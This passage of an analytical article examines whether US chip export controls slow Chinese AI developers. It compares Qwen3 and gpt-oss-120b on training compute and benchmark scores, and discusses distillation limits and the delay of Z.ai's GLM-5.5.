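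A fairer comparison uses two open-weight models released within two weeks of each other in 2025. Alibaba trained a version of Qwen3 with about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with 4.9 × 10²⁴. Qwen3 scored 145.8 and gpt-oss 140.8, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. OpenAI also designed its model to be cheap to run and had little reason to give away its best methods. Still, the comparison shows no sign that Chinese engineers use compute less efficiently than American ones.

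Supporters of the controls reply that efficient methods also help whoever has more chips, and the record so far fits that argument. If efficiency had mainly helped China, the lag should have shrunk, but it was about five months in both May 2025 and April 2026, and no Chinese model has taken the lead.

Efficiency can mostly replace compute for developers following the leaders, but not for those trying to lead. Chinese developers have stayed within several months of American ones with a fraction of the compute, which is close enough to win customers. They may fall further behind if that fraction keeps shrinking, since copying a method still requires enough chips to run it.

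The rule on rented computing will test this, although it took effect just as American companies were making distillation harder. Lin reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly delays updates to existing models, because it affects post-training, while losing compute mainly delays new flagships, which need large training runs from scratch. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, while GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion, was still unfinished. This fits Chan's account of a compute shortage, but GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, so the rule can explain only any further delay.
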